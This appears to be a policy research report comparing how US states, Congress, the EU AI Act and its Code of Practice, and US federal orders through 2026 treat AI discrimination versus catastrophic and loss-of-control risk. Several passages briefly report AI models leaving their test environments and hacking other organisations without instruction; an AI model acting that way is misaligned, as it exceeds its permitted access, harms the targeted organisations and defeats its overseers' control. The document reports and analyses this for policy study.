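Discrimination had a clearer lead in state government documents. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read reports by AI committees in 18 states, most of them published from 2023 to 2025. They used the same 24 categories as Hung and colleagues, but people coded the reports and counted any explicit mention of a risk, however short.

Eleven of the 18 reports (61%) mentioned discrimination or toxic content, and all eleven mentioned unfair discrimination. Nine mentioned unequal performance across groups. Three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and two mentioned dangerous capabilities. None mentioned the possibility that AI might pursue goals that conflict with human ones. (The paper's text gives 13% for the weapons category, but its table gives 16%, which matches three reports.)

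These percentages aren't comparable with the federal ones, because a committee report can run to 100 pages and survey the whole subject, while a federal document may be one section of a bill. The zero also doesn't prove that states are less concerned about loss of control than the federal government is. If each report had the same 5.6% chance of mentioning AI's own goals as a federal document, there would still be a 36% chance that none of the 18 did. But a broad survey of AI would probably mention more risks than a narrow bill, so the zero is somewhat stronger evidence of lower concern than the 36% suggests.

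Migineishvili and colleagues also compared the reports with research literature on AI risks. Of the works in that literature, 48% mention AI pursuing its own goals and 57% mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. Only 17% mention unequal performance, a third of the share among state reports. Part of the contrast comes from the choice of literature, since all of these works set out to classify AI risks. A state committee doesn't have that aim and may leave out a risk because the state can do little about it.

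The committees' tasks probably explain much of the pattern. Ten of the 18 wanted to improve government services with AI, and 11 wanted to help their state's economy. Officials deciding whether an agency should use AI to handle applications have much more reason to ask whether it will treat applicants fairly than whether it could escape human control.

The counts also depend on which reports were selected. Migineishvili and colleagues stopped searching each state once they found a relevant committee. For California, this produced a 2023 report on generative AI, and the state's 2025 report on frontier AI policy is not among the 18 reports.

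Many of the reports that named risks proposed little to reduce them. Several called mainly for more discussion, more data or another committee. Vermont's task force advised against new state regulations specific to AI.

### Hearings, speeches and newspapers

Congressional hearings are harder to sort by harm, because a single witness may discuss both discrimination and catastrophic risk. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three had general titles about rules, principles and legislation. The others were about journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Neither risk had its own hearing, though both could have come up under the general titles. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach examined how they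 talked about AI and regulation, and did not set out to measure how much time each risk received.

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments. Between 2023 and 2026, AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all speeches that dealt with AI and work, which tripled from about 0.19% to 0.57%.

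So attention to AI is divided between these two harms and a third concern, and a rise in the total doesn't by itself mean that either harm received more. Some speeches about work concern algorithmic discrimination, as when a member calls for limits on automated management. But Chueri and Törnberg group such demands with robot taxes and moratoriums under "regulation and restriction", which made up 21.8% of the responses that speakers proposed. Encouraging AI and investing in it made up 55.2%. Members of governing parties favoured these responses more, while opposition members were more likely to describe AI as a threat and to favour regulation. A party's position may therefore change when it enters government, even without new evidence about either harm.

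Where a debate takes place also affects which problems come up. In Germany between November 2017 and November 2019, speakers in parliament, contributors to a government consultation and people quoted in two national newspapers all talked about technology, commerce and education, but civil rights were more prominent in the newspapers than in the other two venues. A researcher who read only the parliamentary record would therefore have underestimated German interest in civil rights. Regulation was among the leading proposals in the newspapers and the consultation, while members of parliament talked more about investment and education.

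This fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of policy venues, but the differences between the German venues changed over time. Regulation became more prominent in both parliament and the newspapers after the government adopted its AI strategy in late 2018. The period studied ended three years before ChatGPT's release, and catastrophic risk was not a main subject in any of the three venues.

For comparison, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) covers 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Of these, 31 were mainly about short-term risks, 11 about long-term risks and 32 about neither. The number of articles jumped in early 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and most of the growth in writing about risk concerned the short term.

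Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces. None of these argued about long-term risk, and most made no central argument about risk. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces and co-wrote two more. They came mostly from mathematics, economics and philosophy, and none was a computer scientist. A few people had a large effect on these numbers, since one mathematician wrote four of the articles.

The Swedish categories only roughly match the two harms. "Short-term" covered racial bias in police face recognition, but also disinformation and lost jobs. "Long-term" covered hypothetical dangers as well as human extinction. Newspaper articles also show what politicians chose to argue in public, which may differ from what their ministries were working on.

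### Signs of change in Congress

Hung and colleagues pool six years of documents, so their totals can't show whether attention to loss of control was rising, though there are signs that it was. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" (U.S. Congress, 2025). His main concern, however, was China, which he expected to use advanced AI for surveillance and suppression.

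Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes another member at the hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda, who asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an advanced system and so create an independent AI actor. Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". One hearing can't establish a trend, but in this case the issue of loss of control reached Congress through a debate about national security.

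The clearest signs came after the federal count ended in January 2026. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, House members asked the Speaker for hearings on incidents in which AI models had left their test environments and hacked other organisations. They wanted Congress to act before such an incident led to "a much larger catastrophe". IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that three senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill in September. People close to the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction.

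Kingdon's theory predicts this kind of rush after alarming events.

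## How the European Union's rules on each harm developed

The European Union was already negotiating an AI law when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but the bill had little to do with catastrophic risk. The version that passed in 2024 included duties for developers of the most capable models, and those duties took effect in August 2025. The rules on hiring, credit and other sensitive uses, which were central to the original bill, will not apply until December 2027.

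### A product-safety law with a list of sensitive uses

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act took its method from EU laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Under these laws, a manufacturer checks a product against broad legal requirements, or in some cases has an outside body check it, and then puts a CE mark on it. Technical standards supply the detail. The Act relies heavily on such standards, as *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes, and that reliance later caused trouble.

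Product laws mostly protect people from injury, but the Commission also wanted the AI Act to protect fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. It proposed the Act three months after the Dutch government resigned because officials had wrongly accused parents of childcare benefits fraud. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, public benefits, policing and border control. AI used as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, also counts as high-risk.

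Both routes depend on what a system is for. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and the 2021 proposal had no rules for such models.

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

Some governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT. The Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, was discussing general-purpose AI by late 2021. The position it adopted in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, would have extended high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could put to high-risk uses. In June 2023, the European Parliament went further by proposing that developers of large models identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It also added a fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk systems. These early proposals for model rules dealt with rights at least as much as disasters.

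In a joint paper of November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying technology to codes of conduct. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with American developers. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties for model developers, partly because a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model can't easily fix the model. Spain, which chaired the Council, brokered a compromise in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models would have to provide some documentation, and only those whose models posed "systemic risk" would have heavier duties.

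This fits Kingdon's theory that a surprise leads to a law when a proposal is ready. It also helped that the bill was already two and a half years old and that most governments wanted to finish it. Negotiators could add a chapter on frontier models to it, so nobody had to persuade the EU to start a new law.

### The duties side by side

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

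The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Researchers often estimate a model's total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the amount of text raises the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

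Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that rivalled some of the best on the market in early 2025 but, by the company's account, fell below the computing threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds, including how many people use it.

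| | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | A listed use, or a role as a safety component | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission |
| Who has duties | The system's developer and the organisation that uses it | The model's developer |
| Main duties before release | Risk management, checks for bias in data, documentation, provision for human oversight | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, and mitigation of systemic risks |
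| Main duties after release | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Continued mitigation, reports of serious incidents, cybersecurity |
| Specific protection against discrimination | Bias checks and, for some users, a rights impact assessment | None, though systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights |
| Duties apply from | 2 December 2027 for listed uses | 2 August 2025 |

On paper, the duties for high-risk systems deal with discrimination much more directly. A company that trains hiring software must examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The Act has no numerical test like the American four-fifths rule.

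The fundamental rights impact assessment is mandatory only for public authorities, private bodies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens applicants with AI doesn't have to carry one out.

These duties are also weaker when the bias comes from a model that another company built. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, explains that the risk management duty covers only risks the developer can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. A firm that builds a CV-screening tool on a large language model may be unable to change how the model responds to a foreign name.

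The duties for models could in principle fill this gap. Developers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles) also mentions "harmful bias and discrimination" as a possible systemic risk. But the articles don't list particular systemic risks, a task that was left to a Code of Practice.

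### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

Signing the Code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society groups took part.

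*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed six systemic risks that every signatory would have to address, the last of which was large-scale discrimination. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) kept discrimination on the list and explained it in more detail, with examples such as the widespread use of a model in high-stakes decisions and a model that passed discriminatory patterns on to many products built on it. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) moved it to a list of risks "for potential consideration".

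| Version | Risks that signatories had to treat as systemic | Status of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Required |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN weapons; manipulation; large-scale discrimination; loss of human oversight | Required |
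| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN attacks and accidents; manipulation; loss of control | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | CBRN attacks and accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; manipulation | An example to draw on when listing possible risks |

Discrimination therefore moved from required to optional in March 2025, and the final version only partly reversed that change. Under *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer first lists the risks that its model might pose, drawing on examples that include non-discrimination. ALLAI (2025), in an analysis of the Code, likewise includes fundamental rights among the types of risk that the list must reflect. The developer then decides which listed risks are systemic, meaning that they are specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and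 can spread at scale.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model marks down job applications written in a regional dialect. The developer should consider discrimination when it compiles the list. But if older and smaller models have the same bias, it can conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. It then doesn't have to write risk scenarios, run evaluations or decide whether the level of risk is acceptable. A developer can't exclude the risks of biological weapons or loss of control in this way, because the Code requires the full process for both. Under the second draft, it couldn't have excluded large-scale illegal discrimination either.

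### The argument over the third draft

The drafters wrote that they made the change to focus the required list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also wrote that some of the removed risks were serious but "better addressed" by other parts of the AI Act or by other laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms.

The first reason depends on how one reads the definition of systemic risk. CDT argued that reach should be enough, because a biased model does large harm if thousands of companies build on it, even if the bias is nothing new. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, the Act's lead negotiators made a similar point in a public letter to the Commission. The wording partly supports the drafters, because it makes "specific to the high-impact capabilities" a condition and mentions reach only as one way for a risk to have a significant impact. The recital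 supports the critics, because it gives discrimination as an example of systemic risk, which would be odd if discrimination could hardly ever qualify. But recitals only guide the interpretation of an EU law and can't override its articles, so the drafters' reading is defensible, though not the only one the Act allows.

CDT also argued that discrimination meets the stricter test. It cited research in which larger models processed African American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is good evidence that greater capability doesn't remove bias, but weaker evidence that the bias is specific to the most capable models, because smaller ones had it too.

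The critics' claims about other laws were better supported. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments that cover fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The requirement does not apply to a company that sells access to a model without running such a service. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant technology companies, does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. EU law has banned direct and indirect discrimination in employment since 2000, but someone who loses a job because of a biased tool normally has to bring a claim against the employer. None of these laws generally requires developers to test a model for discrimination before release.

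Some groups had criticised the priorities from the start. CDT Europe (2024), responding to the first draft, argued that the list treated speculative dangers as more urgent than harms people were already suffering. It asked the drafters to expand the entry on discrimination and to order the list from the least speculative risk to the most. This objection is weaker now, at least for cyber offence, because AI models have since left their test environments and hacked other organisations, though that doesn't weaken the evidence of discrimination.

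Pressure to reduce the burden on companies probably played a part too. One argument for the change was that it made compliance easier by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from groups including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, replied that nearly all of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights, and that Google's and Meta's omitted bias. Rules that copied the industry's list of risks would have the same omissions. Yet the companies didn't get everything they might have wanted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the final safety chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, comments from a platform for sharing AI models, objected to the four required risks and favoured a focus on more immediate concerns.

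Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests that the drafting leaders' backgrounds may also have mattered, because AI safety researchers had influential roles and people tend to find the problems they know. Yoshua Bengio, for example, chaired the group on technical mitigation and also leads the International AI Safety Report. But the leaders' backgrounds can't by themselves explain why they changed their minds between December and March, because the same 13 people led all three drafts and the first two made discrimination a required risk.

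### The 2026 postponement

The duties for models began on schedule in August 2025. The duties for listed high-risk uses were due a year later, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The European Parliament voted on the package on 16 June 2026, as recorded in its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

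The rules for hiring, credit and the other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties for general-purpose models were not delayed, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

The delay will affect discrimination for longer than 16 months. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the rules start will be subject to them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2026 would have had to comply under the old timetable. Under the new one, a private employer can still use it unchanged in 2030 without the Act's high-risk rules applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

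The delay may mean that the EU cares less about discrimination than about catastrophic risk, or it may have happened because the technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and without standards a company would have had to guess what "appropriate" data checks meant. Orrick reports that problems with standards helped drive the extension. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules would have applied a set period after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates.

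The pattern of delays supports this second reading in part. The rules for AI in lifts and machinery were also delayed, though they have little to do with discrimination. The rules for general-purpose models, which had the Code of Practice as a stopgap until standards arrived, were not delayed. The last dispute among legislators was also about products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreements over product-safety laws kept them from a deal in April 2026.

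But unfinished standards explain only part of the delay. The final law has fixed dates, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards are ready early. The law also delayed the fundamental rights impact assessment, as the compliance website Agent Liability EU (2026) had expected. That assessment requires an organisation to describe how it will use a system, whom the system might harm and who will oversee it. Most of this requires no engineering standard. The Act also lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards fall short. The EU organised a stopgap for models and could have tried harder to provide one for hiring tools.

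Most likely, the missing standards made some delay hard to avoid, and a wish to help business made it longer and broader than necessary. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, describes the Commission's aims as simpler rules, lighter burdens on companies and a more competitive technology sector. The model duties may have been kept largely because they were already in force, since postponing a rule that nobody follows yet is easier than withdrawing one that companies have spent money on. If so, officials put competitiveness ahead of preventing discrimination, and the timetable is weak evidence of how they rank discrimination against catastrophic risk.

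The result still contradicts the prediction, based on the strength of evidence, that discrimination would get binding limits first. Some bans that protect equal treatment, such as those on social scoring and most emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025. But developers have had to assess their models for loss of control since August 2025, while the Act does not yet require anyone to check a hiring tool's data for bias. People who suffer discrimination can still sue under older laws, so the EU has postponed prevention and left compensation in place. This is what one would expect if Healy and Malhotra's finding about disaster spending carried over to AI.

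### What the Omnibus did for fairness

The Omnibus also removed an obstacle to finding bias. To compare how often a tool rejects applicants from different ethnic groups, a company needs to know or estimate each applicant's ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as sensitive data, which companies generally can't process without a specific legal ground. It doesn't treat sex and age this way, so checking for gaps between men and women was already much easier than checking for gaps between ethnic groups.

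The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to look for bias. The new Article 4a extends this exception to other AI systems and to models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and a company can't rely on the exception if anonymised or synthetic data would be enough. It must also limit access to the data and delete them on time. As Orrick points out, the amendment creates no duty to look for bias. It will help companies that want to test their tools, but those that don't want to can carry on as before until December 2027.

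Legislators also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The third draft of the Code had made both risks optional, along with discrimination, and rights groups had protested about all three. On discrimination, legislators granted a legal permission and set a later deadline, but the two bans make it hard to argue that the EU had lost interest in fundamental rights altogether.

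### Staff and supervision

Total staff numbers don't show how many people work on each harm. The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but the office also promotes research and innovation. France's data protection authority alone has about 300, most of whom deal with matters other than AI. National equality bodies handle complaints about schools, housing and shops as well as software.

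The Omnibus complicated the division of work between these bodies. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include policing, border control, the courts and finance. It is responsible, for example, for a hiring assistant that a model developer builds on its own model and sells, but a national authority is usually responsible if another firm builds a similar assistant on the same model. The AI Office has so far concentrated on the risks of powerful models, but from December 2027 it will also have to judge whether some hiring tools treat applicants fairly.

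## How US federal policy on each harm changed

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. Federal AI policy has come mostly from presidential orders and agency statements, which a new president can withdraw in a day. The Biden administration tried to deal with both discrimination and catastrophic risk, and in 2025 the Trump administration cancelled much of that work. Policy on the two harms then diverged. Federal officials argued that correcting an AI system for bias may deceive consumers, but in 2026 they decided to expand the testing of frontier models because one model was exceptionally good at hacking.

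### The Biden years

The White House's nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, was mainly about how automated systems treat ordinary people. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both harms. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to make companies tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and share the results of their safety tests. For discrimination, the order mostly told agencies to write guidance for groups such as landlords, federal contractors and benefits offices. The approaches differed because the government already had laws against discrimination but none that made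 a developer report a dangerous model.

In March 2024 the White House budget office issued rules for the government's own use of AI. The rules distinguished "rights-impacting" uses, such as helping decide who got a federal benefit, from "safety-impacting" uses, such as controlling a dam. Agencies had to test and monitor both. For rights-impacting uses they also had to look for discrimination and reduce it, and tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them. "Safety" here mostly meant product safety, so the two categories don't correspond to discrimination and catastrophic risk.

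In their joint statement of April 2024, the agencies said that existing civil rights and consumer laws applied to automated systems and that they would enforce those laws. The statement created no new duties, so its effect depended on who ran the agencies.

### Discrimination policy after January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. In April he ordered agencies to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed and to give its enforcement low priority. In September the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. The April order wasn't specifically about AI, but it matters a great deal for AI because disparate treatment cases require proof of intent, and a biased tool often involves none. Workers can still sue because Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991,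 and the order could not repeal that law.

In April 2025, the budget office also replaced its two categories with a single one, "high-impact" AI. Agencies still had to test such systems and assess their effects, but they no longer had a separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination.

In July 2025 Trump signed an order on the language models that agencies buy, called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), point out that its list of objectionable ideas included "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". They accept that the order may well be lawful, since a government can generally choose what speech to endorse in its own purchases, but they object to applying the same preferences to private companies.

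The administration also wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a bill, and an attempt to add it to a defence bill also failed. That December, Trump signed *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

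The order threatened state rules on both harms. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) said the likely targets included requirements for transparency and bias testing, while child safety laws were exempt. But the order's main example of a bad law was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. ZwillGen also noted a reversal at the FTC, whose earlier guidance had warned companies that they could be liable for biased algorithms, whereas now they might face legal risk for correcting the bias.

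### The FTC's proposal

The FTC missed its March deadline and released its proposal on 1 July 2026. The proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices.

According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (Arnold & Porter, 2026), the FTC believes AI companies have claimed, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to do what users ask as accurately as technology and resources allow, so users reasonably expect this. A company that secretly steers a system towards another goal may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with state law. Hallucinations, the ordinary errors of language models, don't count as deception in themselves because companies don't design them into their systems. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its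 aims, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

When it announced the proposal, the FTC wrote that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". Arnold & Porter interpret this as a concern that a developer who could be liable for a customer's discriminatory decisions will adjust its model to prevent them.

Such an adjustment can make a tool more or less accurate, depending on what was wrong with the tool. Suppose a screening tool picks 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and 63 of those 80 people are good at the job. The vendor then adjusts it to pick 40 of each. If 4 of the 10 men it now rejects and 7 of the 10 women it adds are good at the job, the total rises to 66, so the tool is both fairer and more accurate. If only 2 of the 10 added women are good at the job, the total falls to 61, and an employer who had asked for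 the best candidates has some reason to complain. The FTC's reasoning applies only to the second case. Even then, federal disparate-impact law may not require the adjustment, since the employer can defend the original tool as job-related.

The American Civil Liberties Union (2026) gives a real example of the first kind. LinkedIn's recommendation algorithm promoted men over women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, which had nothing to do with their qualifications. In a letter from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia likewise argued that AI outputs aren't neutral to begin with, because developers shape them at every stage, from choosing training data to fine-tuning. They added that most customers expect a product to comply with the law, so a hiring tool that follows discrimination law is unlikely to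 surprise them.

The ACLU's letter compares work against bias with work against catastrophic risk. Developers already train models to refuse to help with weapons of mass destruction, even when the training data would let the models answer. A user who asks for such help doesn't get it, yet few people would call the refusal deceptive. The FTC partly answers this in its proposal by saying that consumers wouldn't expect output that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect. The ACLU replies that unlawful hiring discrimination isn't protected speech either, so consumers shouldn't expect it from an AI system any more than they expect weapons instructions.

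Civil liberties groups opposed the proposal, but they defended AI companies' choices on different grounds. Public Knowledge and its co-authors argue that training a model involves editorial judgement, which the First Amendment protects. They compare the proposal to requiring newspapers either to be accurate in the government's opinion or to carry a prominent disclaimer. They also warn that a future FTC could use the same power over what models say about climate science or vaccines. This argument could weaken civil rights law if companies used it to claim that their hiring algorithms were speech. The ACLU avoids the problem by treating a chatbot's answers as speech and a hiring decision as conduct, which governments may regulate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

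The proposal's case for preemption is weak. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that a company can obey both laws by correcting bias and saying so. The remaining argument is that Colorado's law obstructs the purposes of federal law. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this theory, known as obstacle preemption, "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty, who advised the previous FTC chair, adds that the FTC never says outright in the statement that any state law conflicts with the FTC Act. The attorneys general argue that only Congress or the courts could settle that question.

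The consultation closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC had not published a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC intends to enforce Section 5, but it could still make companies cautious about correcting bias because they can't easily tell how much disclosure would satisfy the agency.

### The retreat on safety

Revoking Biden's order also ended the reporting rules for large models. The US AI Safety Institute had tested frontier models since 2024. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

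The retreat was only partial. CAISI kept testing models under voluntary agreements, with instructions to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Misuse therefore remained a priority under this new label, but the list omitted loss of control. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended research on how to understand and control AI systems. It also recommended deleting references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's guidance on managing AI risks.

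Federal policy on AI discrimination had already changed by April 2025, more than a year before an executive order gave security agencies the main role in testing frontier models. As Kingdon's politics stream would suggest, a change of president explains this timing better than Baumgartner and Jones's theory, which implies that discrimination should lose priority when security officials take over AI policy. The election set back work on both harms, but only safety later benefited from a shock that alarmed the new administration.

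### Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 order

That shock came in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave selected organisations access first so they could repair their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

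The Mythos announcement made visible a danger that officials had known mainly from forecasts, though it wasn't a focusing event in the strict sense because it did no harm. The government also already had people who dealt with hackers. Within weeks the White House had drafted an executive order. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Trump cancelled the release of a stricter version in May, saying it could hurt American competitiveness. He signed a weaker one on 2 June.

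The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is almost entirely about cybersecurity. Its main provisions give work to federal agencies:

| Measure | Who must carry it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the cyber defences of federal systems | Defence and homeland security officials | 30 days |
| Set up a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws, with companies taking part voluntarily | Treasury, with security agencies | 30 days |
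| Create classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold for "covered frontier models" | Treasury and security agencies; the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered | 60 days |
| Design a voluntary scheme for early government access to those models | The same agencies | 60 days |
| Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI for hacking | Attorney General | None |

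A developer that joins the voluntary scheme can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one. If a company planned to give a model to banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 November, the government could have it from 2 August. The order does not require developers to submit a model, wait for approval or fix problems that officials find. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

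BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that the May draft had allowed 90 days of access. Some industry officials had wanted 14. Axios credits David Sacks, a former AI adviser who still had influence in the White House, with shortening the period and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. This is roughly what Wilson's reasoning predicts when a few companies have much to lose from a rule. But Trump himself disliked the earlier draft, so industry pressure may not have been decisive.

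The order doesn't mention discrimination or loss of control, and only part of it is relevant to loss of control. A system that escaped human control might well need to break into computers, so tests of hacking ability can help show what it could do. But they don't show whether a model would act against its developers' instructions or hide its intentions. A model also wouldn't qualify as a "covered frontier model" for being good at designing a pathogen, because the threshold depends only on cyber capabilities. The part on criminal law is aimed at people who use AI to hack, and does little about the kind of incident that later alarmed House members, in which AI models hacked other organisations without being told to.

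The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the order's purpose as an "early look" at certain powerful models and the danger as software vulnerabilities. As described, the order addresses one form of misuse, which fits the prediction that misuse would get attention before loss of control.

The administration has sometimes gone further than the order. The attorneys general who opposed the FTC's proposal mentioned that the administration had delayed the release of some models because they could uncover cybersecurity vulnerabilities. They cited a July 2026 Anthropic statement on a government directive to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A government that can get a company to withdraw a model has more influence than its voluntary testing scheme suggests. But this case was also about hacking, and such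 improvised action gives developers no standard to meet in advance.

### Bills in Congress

A statute would be harder to reverse than an order. Members of Congress have proposed several, which differ in which harm they address.

| Bill | Catastrophic risk | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Audits of leading developers twice a year | A three-year freeze on state AI development laws, which could include bias rules |
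| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate, September 2025) | Compulsory federal testing of advanced models, including for loss of control | Not a main subject |
| AI Civil Rights Act (both chambers, December 2025) | Not a main subject | A ban on discriminatory algorithms in important decisions, with independent evaluations |

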